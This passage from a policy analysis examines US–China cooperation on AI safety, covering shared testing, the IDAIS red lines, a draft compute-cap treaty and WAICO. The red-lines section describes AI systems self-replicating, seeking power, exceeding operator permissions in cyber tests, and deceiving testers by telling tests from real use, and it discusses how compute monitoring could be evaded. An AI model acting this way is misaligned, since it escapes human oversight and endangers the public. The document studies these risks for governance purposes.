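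| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data or computing power; legal liability; pilot projects |

The two countries agreed most on ordinary product quality, and only moderately on the dangerous capabilities that Xiao, Sheehan, and MacCarthy and Schonander all want to discuss. Both wanted developers to test their models, but American documents focused more on weapons and cyberattacks, while Chinese evaluations focused more on controlling politically sensitive content. This difference is not necessarily a reason to avoid the subject, since the two sides would have little to teach each other if they already used the same tests.

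The results are dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, and Donald Trump has since rescinded the most important of these, Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. China's interest in frontier risks has also grown. Its monthly output of research papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI cited in a Jewish World Review column. The researchers also did not formally measure how consistently different readers coded the passages, so another team might have drawn the line between "moderate" and "weak" elsewhere.

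Siddiqui and colleagues recommend dividing the topics among several groups. Governments would discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to stop non-state actors from stealing model weights (the learned numbers needed to run a model). Standards bodies such as ISO would handle the reliability of commercial products. An existing industry coalition for labelling the origin of media would bring in Chinese companies. Track II dialogues would take up newer ideas, such as registering models above a certain size.

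Similar wording in the two countries' documents does not mean that their diplomats can agree. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, surveyed seven people who had worked on US–China dialogues for the American government and six who were involved in Track II work on AI safety. They rated 12 possible topics from 1 to 5, both for their value and for the chance of meaningful progress in official talks. Both groups thought that cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about almost every topic.

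When Kimmel combined the two ratings, the leading topics were nuclear risk; help with chemical, biological and similar weapons; biosecurity controls on models; and non-state actors. This supports Xiao's decision to put misuse first. The poll had 13 respondents, found mostly through Kimmel's own contacts, so it is weak evidence of what experts in general think. The gap between the groups is still plausible, because the former officials had seen earlier US–China agreements fail.

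### Which research rivals can share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, approached the problem from the other direction and asked what could go wrong. Their 22-member team, all at Western institutions, ran no experiment. They identified four ways in which joint safety research could harm a participant, and judged how far each applied to four areas of research:

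- The work could advance the most capable AI everywhere, including its dangerous abilities.
- It could help a rival more than it helps the country sharing the work.
- It could expose other secrets, such as weak points in a power grid.
- It could give a rival the opportunity to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in jointly written software.

Researchers in the United States and China already work together on AI more than those of any other two countries. Using a database of publications, Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common home of American researchers' foreign co-authors on AI safety papers, and had remained so since. However, Americans wrote a large majority of their safety papers without any foreign co-author. These figures count papers, so they do not show whether the joint work dealt with anything sensitive.

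| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

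Protocols are the most promising because they mostly record what both sides already know. They include common definitions of an AI incident and standards for protecting model weights. Verification methods are also promising because they only need to check claims a developer has already made, such as how much computing power it used. A rival could build in a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance, but publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce that risk. Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computing centre built for safety research can also be used to train more powerful models.

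All three proposals include an exchange on testing, although evaluations are among the harder areas for cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues do not advise governments to avoid the subject. Their ratings suggest that governments could share much about how to run a trustworthy test, which is closer to a protocol, but little of the evaluation itself, including its questions, prompts and detailed results. Sheehan similarly suggests that the two sides discuss their broader approaches to testing if direct technical exchanges seem too risky.

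### An example: testing for help with biological weapons

The US and Chinese governments might each want to know whether a new model would help someone with little training make a biological weapon. A thorough test has several stages, and at each stage the two sides could share some information but would have to withhold other details.

| Stage | What they could exchange | What they would withhold |
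|---|---|---|
| Decide whom the test is about | The type of person, such as a novice working alone | Intelligence on real groups, and which methods of attack seem most feasible |
| Write questions and tasks | How many there are, who checked them and how experts scored the answers | The questions and answers |
| Get the model to do its best | Whether testers tried to get past its safeguards, and for how long | The prompts and techniques that worked |
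| Measure how much it helps people | The size and design of the trial, and the overall result | The participants' work and any detailed instructions |
| Decide what to do | What kind of result would delay a release, and which types of safeguard would follow | The exact rules of the safeguards and known ways around them |

The two sides would first have to establish that their tests measured the same thing. *Promising Topics* describes a Chinese safety benchmark, run by a think tank under the industry ministry, that in 2024 listed hazardous chemicals under "content security" alongside gambling and pornography. A test of that kind checks whether a model produces forbidden text, whereas Biden's order was concerned with how much more a model would help a weapon-maker than the internet already does. A Chinese standard did mention chemical and biological weapons in 2024, but a later draft removed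 the reference.

Safety tests that measure different things can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose one model refuses 99 of 100 dangerous requests but gives expert help to anyone who gets past its safeguards, while a second refuses only 60 but offers little more than a search engine would. The first looks safer in a test of refusals, and the second in a test of how much help a model can give. For an open model the second test matters more, since users can remove the refusals. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 rejected requests for help making biological weapons less reliably than American models did. That is a reason for concern, but a refusal rate alone does not show how useful Kimi's answers would have been.

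Even basic facts about a trial, such as the number of participants, would be useful. Suppose 100 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills, half with the model's help and half with only the internet. If 12 of the 50 succeed with the model and 5 of the 50 without it, the model seems to raise the success rate from 10% to 24%. But with groups this small, the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 28 percentage points. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would narrow to between 7 and 21 points.

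A government could sincerely announce "no significant effect" after the smaller trial and still have missed a serious danger. The other government could see this possibility from the number of participants, without learning anything about biology. The two sides could also agree on a minimum size for such trials, which is the kind of protocol that Bucknall and colleagues consider safe to share.

### Whether sharing helps a rival

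Critics can object that such talks would reveal a country's weaknesses or improve its rival's models. Bucknall and colleagues illustrate the second danger with elicitation techniques, which testers use to draw out abilities that ordinary use might not show. Telling a model to "think step by step" began as one such technique. It improved performance on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their systems. A precise test of a dangerous ability can also serve as a target for someone who wants a model to have that ability.

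Sharing test questions can also spoil the test. A developer that knows the questions can train its model on them, by accident or on purpose, and the score then no longer measures what the model can do with new questions.

The danger of revealing weaknesses is just as real, because the former US officials whom Chow cited valued the talks partly as a way to learn about China's weaknesses. If one side described a trick that still defeats its safeguards, the other could use it against every product that relies on those safeguards.

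Supporters reply that governments can choose what to share. Sheehan favours sharing techniques that add much more safety than capability. If a technique would make a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable", he would want even adversaries to adopt it. The reasoning is sound, since a catastrophe caused by a rival's model could cross borders. But no one can measure safety in percentages like these, so officials would have to rely on specialists' conflicting judgements.

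In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. This precedent supports sharing simple AI safety methods. However, some AI safety techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, also make models more useful, whereas permissive action links do not make weapons more powerful.

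The governments could also reduce the risk by keeping their test questions private and exchanging only harmless samples, or by describing a weakness only after fixing it. Bucknall and colleagues point to early experiments with secure environments where one party can test another's model while the test data stays private. None of this removes the risk from the most sensitive subjects, so a government might reasonably refuse to discuss cyberattack tests but agree to compare methods for designing trials.

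The argument also depends on how far apart the two countries' models are. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models only about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with about 15% earlier in the year, China Daily reported. With a gap this small, Chinese developers would probably discover many of the withheld methods themselves, and their models will soon have whatever dangerous abilities American ones have. But small improvements also matter more when the competition is close. On balance, these considerations favour sharing the design of tests and the reasons for safeguards, which do little to improve a model, and being much more careful with elicitation.

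Another criticism is that the talks could make both governments look responsible without achieving anything. Kimmel acknowledges that either side might want only an announcement. Exchanging methods requires few resources, so an unproductive meeting would do little harm unless the governments used it as a reason to postpone safety measures at home.

### What the governments have taken up

During the Beijing summit in May 2026, Scott Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying the aim was to make sure such actors "don't get a hold of these models". Taken literally, that aim would be hard to reconcile with open-source models, which anyone can download. Trump's AI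 plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release them too. A protocol that both governments could follow would therefore have to deal mainly with how people use models and with safeguards that are hard to remove.

Before the November exchange, the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) proposed in a commentary, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, that the two sides start by agreeing on a classification of AI risks. It argued that they could not coordinate if they disagreed about what counted as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control. A California state senator told the account that Washington might move slowly and that his state could try out cooperation first.

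According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the exchange Bessent described in his 10 November speech would cover methods for testing advanced models "before their release" and best practices for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". Sheehan, and MacCarthy and Schonander, had recommended something similar in July. Neither government has published a list of tests to compare or named the experts who would compare them.

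Some commentators already want more than an exchange. Five days after the Shenzhen summit, Gilad Abiri argued in the Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

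## Red lines and binding limits for the most advanced AI

Comparing tests does not restrict what either country builds. Some experts want the two governments to ban certain kinds of AI system or cap the computing power used to train a system. Scientists from both countries have called for red lines since 2023, and in 2025 four researchers at an American institute drafted a full international agreement. Neither government has accepted these limits.

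### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the meetings, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the IDAIS website. Participants have signed a joint statement at each of the five meetings. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) names some of the Shanghai signatories, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names four of the London signatories.

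| Meeting | Some signatories at US institutions | Some signatories at Chinese institutions | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Russell; Dawn Song (Berkeley); Max Tegmark (MIT) | Yao; Zhang; Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | Register powerful models, monitor large data centres, shut down systems that cross red lines |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Russell; Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT) | Yao; Zhang; Fu Ying; Zhang Peng (head of Zhipu AI) | Five specific red lines |
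| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Russell; Gillian Hadfield (Johns Hopkins); Sam Bowman (Anthropic) | Yao; Zhang; Fu; Tang Jie (Zhipu AI) | Emergency plans, proof of safety for powerful models, research on verification |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) | Yao; Fu; Zhu Yibo (StepFun) | Verifiable red lines on behaviour, safety checks by developers, research on AI that is safe by design |
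| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Russell | Yao; Zhang | Testing and delayed release of models with dangerous cyber abilities, under a legal compact |

*Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by Russell's research centre, CHAI, contains the first statement in English and Chinese. In it, the scientists asked governments to register every model above a certain level of ability, including open-source copies. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with all copies. A company can do that on its own servers, but no one can shut down every copy of an open model that thousands of people have downloaded, and almost all of China's models are open. The scientists did not define the red lines until five months later, in Beijing.

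IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), written in Venice, dealt with enforcement. It proposed "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability at which a model might be close to a red line. A developer whose model passed one would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve it before any further training or release. The statement also called for research into ways for states to check one another's claims, including declarations of large training runs. Futurism complained that it was vague about the risks themselves. The Venice text is vague on its own, but it refers back to the Beijing list, which is much more specific.

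The Shanghai signatories were more alarmed. They wrote that some existing systems already showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them.

The London statement, printed in full in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), is narrower and more urgent. It warns that within a year, non-state actors with very few resources will gain some cyberattack abilities that only states used to have, and says the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate the response. Governments and developers would jointly set thresholds for cyber ability. A model above a threshold would need testing before release, and its developer might have to delay making it widely available. The scientists want this in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They mention loss of control only as a later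 danger.

After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from one of the organisations behind the dialogues. Their enthusiasm did not commit them to adopting the red lines. None of the five meetings has taken place in the United States.

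Noema compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War helped lead to treaties on nuclear testing and missile defence. Those treaties limited weapons that governments owned, but private companies build most frontier models, so their signatures matter too. The Beijing signatories included the head of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research but no one from an American AI developer, though Bowman signed in Venice six months later.

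### Could anyone detect a breach?

The World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes red lines on what people do with AI from red lines on what AI systems do by themselves. The 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons restricts people, while most of the lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concern the systems. Several of these lines concern what a system is able to do, even if it never does it, so testers can look for a breach before anyone is harmed.

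The proposed rule bars an AI system from **copying or improving itself**, or creating a new system of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance. Testers can give a model access to a spare computer and see whether it can start a working copy of itself there. An escaped copy would be much harder to find, because it could run on any rented server with enough chips.

Self-improvement is difficult to define. Suppose a researcher approves a month of automated experiments with one click, and AI agents use the results to build a better model. The company could say a human approved the work, and an inspector reading its records would have trouble proving otherwise. This problem has become pressing. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 about the safety risks of automating AI development. Dario Amodei,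 Anthropic's chief executive, was among them. The signatories warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

**Seeking power.** Under this red line, no AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". An agent that gives itself administrator rights to finish a task has gained power, and the computer's logs would probably show it, but people could still disagree about whether the gain was undue. A more testable rule would forbid agents to exceed the permissions their operators gave them. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 cases of roughly this kind, in which agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions during controlled cyber tests (Dong, 2026, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*).

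**Helping to make weapons.** An AI system must not substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Trials comparing novices with and without a model's help can measure part of this increase. According to the London statement, controlled studies have already found that models give substantial help in writing virology protocols, compared with the internet alone. Making a weapon takes much more than a protocol, so whether any model has crossed the line depends on what counts as "substantially". Each government would also have to largely trust the other's test results, since neither would share the questions and answers.

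**Carrying out cyberattacks.** This red line forbids systems that can autonomously carry out attacks causing serious financial losses or equivalent harm. In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed the intrusion, but outsiders could not tell that AI agents had acted autonomously until OpenAI identified the agents as its own. So detecting an attack is fairly easy, but proving a breach of this red line requires the developer's records.

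Some models may already have crossed a red line. The London statement says that frontier systems can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. If that ability is enough to cause serious losses, a model breaches the red line just by having it. The scientists in London asked for tests, delays and controlled access for such models, which suggests that they no longer expected to prevent the ability from emerging.

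**Deceiving its makers.** A system must not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines. This breach is the hardest to detect, because a model that successfully deceives its testers looks safe. According to Fattahi's (2026) summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use. Testers can catch some deception by comparing a model's conduct in both settings or examining its internal workings, but a clean result cannot rule it out. This also weakens confidence in tests for the other four lines.

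Laboratories have nevertheless started to measure whether models cross red lines. Concordia AI reported that in 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory checked whether 18 leading models had crossed red lines or earlier warning levels in areas including cyberattacks, biological risks, deception and self-replication. Warning levels allow regulators to act before a model reaches a red line.

The Beijing statement would enforce the lines by making developers prove that their systems will not cross them. An international audit would check each country's regulations, and a country that failed would lose access to global markets. That penalty would have limited effect between the United States and China, which already restrict much of their trade in AI.

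More than 200 scientists and politicians made a wider appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, in September 2025 and set 2026 as their target (Jackson 2025, *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*). They asked for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable" limits, and Russell and Zeng Yi both support the appeal. Governments had not concluded such an agreement by early December 2026.

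### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose limiting computing power, which is easier to measure than deception, to stop developers from building superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has warned about the danger of superintelligence for many years. The draft agreement gives China a central role, but no Chinese institution took part in writing it.

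Scher and colleagues believe that developers will not learn to control superintelligence before they build it, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. The halt could last for decades. Governments might lift it once researchers had reliably solved AI control problems for years and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence.

The draft measures a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. These are called floating-point operations, or FLOP.

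| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

Under the agreement's upper limit, no one could again train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and they consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low. Governments could change both thresholds during or after the negotiations.

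### From chips to the size of a training run

An inspector who knows how many chips a developer used, how fast they are and how long they ran can estimate the size of the run:

FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Assume that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and that the developer achieves 40% of it in practice. A run on 2,000 chips for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, then comes to

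2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is about twice the upper limit, so the draft would forbid it. The same run on 500 chips would use about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, so the developer could carry it out with approval.

With the same assumptions, the time needed to reach each threshold falls quickly as the number of chips grows.

| Chips | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
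|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

The draft would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000. As the first row of the table shows, a hidden group of 16 chips could pass the lower threshold in under three weeks without approval, but would need years to pass the upper one. If someone linked 100 such groups in different places, and the connections did not slow them down, the 1,600 chips would reach the upper threshold in 18 days, at a cost of about $50 million. Real connections would slow them, perhaps considerably, but inspectors would still have to look for scattered chips as well as large data centres.

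Occasional inspections would not work because a data centre with 100,000 chips could break the limit in less than a day, as the last row shows. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuous physical access until engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips that can report whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one.

### Finding the chips and restricting research

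Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips by combining sales records, mandatory declarations, data on electricity use, whistleblower tips and short-notice inspections. New chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues reject the simpler option of monitoring only new chips, because a large enough hidden stock of old ones would be dangerous however many new ones were monitored. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would reassure anyone, because each country would assume the other was hiding chips.

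A cap on computing power weakens as researchers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²², after four years. Shortly afterwards, a developer could train it without approval. A single invention can also bring years of such gains at once. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing power required by a factor of about seven.

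The draft therefore restricts research as well. Scher and colleagues call this "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. Scientists could keep working on narrow applications such as self-driving cars, while governments would forbid research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would check that approved training runs use only methods on an agreed list. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so governments could track it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

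This is probably the hardest part of the plan to verify. Developing a new algorithm may take only a few people and a small number of chips, whereas a data centre needs a building and a great deal of electricity. American officials would also have little reason to believe a Chinese researcher who denied doing secret work while the Chinese government was listening, and Chinese officials could be just as suspicious of Americans.

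Critics could also object that governments would abuse these powers. Scher and colleagues concede that authorities could misuse centralised computing and the tracking of researchers, but reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that succeeded in building and controlling superintelligence would leave it in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. This reply is reasonable if superintelligence is close, but it will not reassure someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely and so sees little benefit in the new surveillance.

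Scher and colleagues admit other drawbacks too. The United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections could reveal secrets, and the halt would hurt companies and financial markets. The halt would also leave existing chips in place, so a country that abandoned the agreement could resume training quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would delay such a country by a decade or more, but they didn't propose this because they wanted to preserve safe uses of AI.

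If a country cheated or stayed outside the agreement, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt its work, a phrase broad enough to include sabotage or force. Sabotage or force between two nuclear powers would be extremely dangerous, so in practice the agreement would depend on both wanting to keep it.

### A path from first steps to a full agreement

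Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all of this at once, so their plan begins with confidence-building and transparency measures and moves to the full agreement as political support grows. For example, the two presidents might first declare that neither country will build superintelligence until it is safe. Their governments could then exchange information about their largest data centres and later try out inspections at a few of them. Binding limits would follow once both sides had confidence in the inspections, and other countries would join.

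The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that runs the agreement, with room for other powerful states later. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. They therefore propose offering other governments security and access to computing for permitted uses, and imposing sanctions on those that refuse. Middle powers may want to start the process themselves. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain could use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs support from Washington and Beijing.

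The staged plan waits for trust to grow, so its limits could be the wrong ones by the time governments adopt them. Scher and colleagues thought their limits would be sufficient if governments adopted them in 2025. They also warned that once AI can do a substantial part of AI research, governments must control how people run existing models as well as limit new training. The letter from AI company employees suggests that this point was close by July 2026.

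### Whether arms control is the right model

Chris McGuire, who served in the Biden administration, wants the official talks to produce agreements that restrict both countries. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he expects such agreements to limit Chinese AI development to some degree and American capabilities only modestly. He also wants tighter export controls, to keep the American lead as large as possible, and sees no contradiction because the talks would deal only with safety. This would appeal to Washington, which would accept a small restriction in exchange for limits on its main rival. Beijing could object that such an agreement would keep it in second place while American controls continued to cut off its supply of chips.

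McGuire's approach and the draft agreement both involve limits on the United States and China, but the agreement's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would apply equally to both countries and erase the American lead that McGuire wants to preserve.

Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, does not expect arms control but thinks the two governments could define red lines on subjects such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander consider even this too ambitious for the next phase. They oppose aiming for a treaty or "even shared norms", because in a negotiation each side would adopt safety measures only in return for a concession. Each government would then have a reason to delay testing its models, which it ought to do for its own sake. They also think the two countries first have to restore a minimum of trust. Red lines and restrictions on releasing models might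 come later.

One answer is that countries have used arms control because they did not trust each other. The Venice statement points out that reliable verification has allowed states to reach agreements despite wider tensions. A second answer is that exchanging best practices cannot help when neither country will slow down unless the other does. But both answers assume that someone can verify the limits, and methods for doing this with AI are still at an early stage. MacCarthy and Schonander have the stronger case for the next few meetings, but their case would be weaker if AI developed dangerous abilities before the two countries came to trust each other.

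James Andrew Lewis gives other reasons to doubt that arms control fits AI yet, namely that the two countries view the risks differently and that data is scarce. The joint statements show that prominent scientists in both countries agree about many of the risks, but these scientists do not speak for their governments. Differences in how governments view the risks can decide whether they accept a halt, and better methods of counting chips would not resolve them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each country would lose 50 units from a halt and 10,000 from a catastrophe that the halt would prevent. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% expects to lose 1,000 units without a halt, so it would accept one. A government that puts the risk at 0.1% expects to lose only 10, so it would refuse.

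Lewis's point about data also applies to the draft agreement, which concedes that the dangerous level of training is unknown and argues that this uncertainty is a reason to set the limit low. But negotiators usually find it easier to accept a definite sacrifice when they can show what they will get in return.

The delayed releases that the scientists proposed in London would demand much less than a halt, because developers could continue to train powerful models. A delay is fairly easy to verify, since everyone can see a public release, but an inspector would still need access to a model's test results to know whether a delay was required. Delays would be harder on companies that publish their models. An American company with a closed model can give selected defenders early access while it repairs flaws, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A Chinese company that publishes its model for download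 cannot recall it, so it would have to wait until the danger had passed.

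## Competing plans for who should write global AI rules

An AI agreement between the United States and China would bind only those two countries. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a country that has not consented to it, and a looser norm has even less force for outsiders. If the two countries agreed that developers must test frontier models before release, a company in Abu Dhabi could still release an untested one.

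How much this matters depends on the norm. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to UN figures in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026). A limit on very large training runs would therefore cover most of its targets if only these two countries signed. Police and companies in many countries would have to help enforce a rule against misuse, because a criminal can download an open model and run it anywhere.

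The Chinese and US governments disagree about who should write global AI rules. China wants global governance with a large role for developing countries, and has founded an organisation for it. The Trump administration rejects global rules and prefers coalitions of partners.

### China's plans, 2023 to 2026

Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative is a short list of principles, one of which is that states should "respect other countries' national sovereignty" when they supply AI abroad, according to The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. It also opposes exclusive groups of states and supports UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI.

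Chinese scholars made a similar case that year. In *International Rules of Artificial Intelligence*, Lu, Tian and colleagues (2023) accused Western governments of trying to monopolise the rules through "small circles" of allies. They thought developing countries were in a weak position partly because their AI industries were behind and they lacked the motivation to take part.

In July 2025, three days after Donald Trump published his AI plan, China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. The plan had 13 points, ranging from data and energy to safety, and in it China promised to help poorer countries gain real access to AI. At the conference, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

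Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed at the end of the month. The list below comes from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. SESEC counts Russia as part of Asia.

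| Region | Founding members | Joined in late July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
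| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The Next Web put the total at 38 about a month after the founding. No major Western democracy has joined.

The agreement commits WAICO to developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. SESEC says WAICO's three priorities are to build members' ability to use AI through training and joint research, match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work on AI governance.

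A Council of members makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups. SESEC's summary mentions no power to inspect developers, test models or penalise members, so WAICO could spread norms but would have difficulty enforcing them.

In its 2023 initiative, China supported creating a new institution through the UN, whereas WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026).

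### How supporters and critics read WAICO

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and played down any conflict with the UN. He called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative and argued that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan's President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev thought WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping AI's future.

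Li proposed WAICO in July 2025, and that December the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate under its leadership on the supply of chips, minerals and AI. This order makes it less likely that China created WAICO in response to Pax Silica, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, has claimed. Xiao has noted that IAPP's view is popular in US policy circles. Rivalry with Pax Silica may still have made Beijing hurry.

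Other critics doubt that WAICO will do much. Tanner and colleagues report that speakers at a private Brookings discussion a week after the signing described WAICO as "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. Ten of the 29 founders are African, so the speakers were wrong to say that it had few African participants. Their doubt about commitments is better founded, because the organisation has few powers.

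Analysts at CEIAS, a Central European think tank, take WAICO more seriously. One warned that Serbia's membership lends European legitimacy to an alternative to rights-based governance, but judged China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far. CEIAS also published the view that treating WAICO mainly as a body for setting norms may be a mistake. WAICO's priorities support that view, because two of the three concern access to technology and trade in it.

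Norms could spread through that trade anyway. A ministry that trains its staff in China and builds its services on Chinese models may adopt Chinese tests and technical standards because they come with the product. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), China plans some 5,000 training opportunities for developing countries. Its best models are cheap to run and free to download, which makes the offer more attractive. But Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be allowed to download the companies' models. If Beijing stopped the downloads, it would weaken other countries' main reason to follow its lead.

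### The American coalitions

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Two days later, before meeting Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). Within hours Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain under human control. In Shenzhen that November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi repeated his call for human control, according to Euronews.

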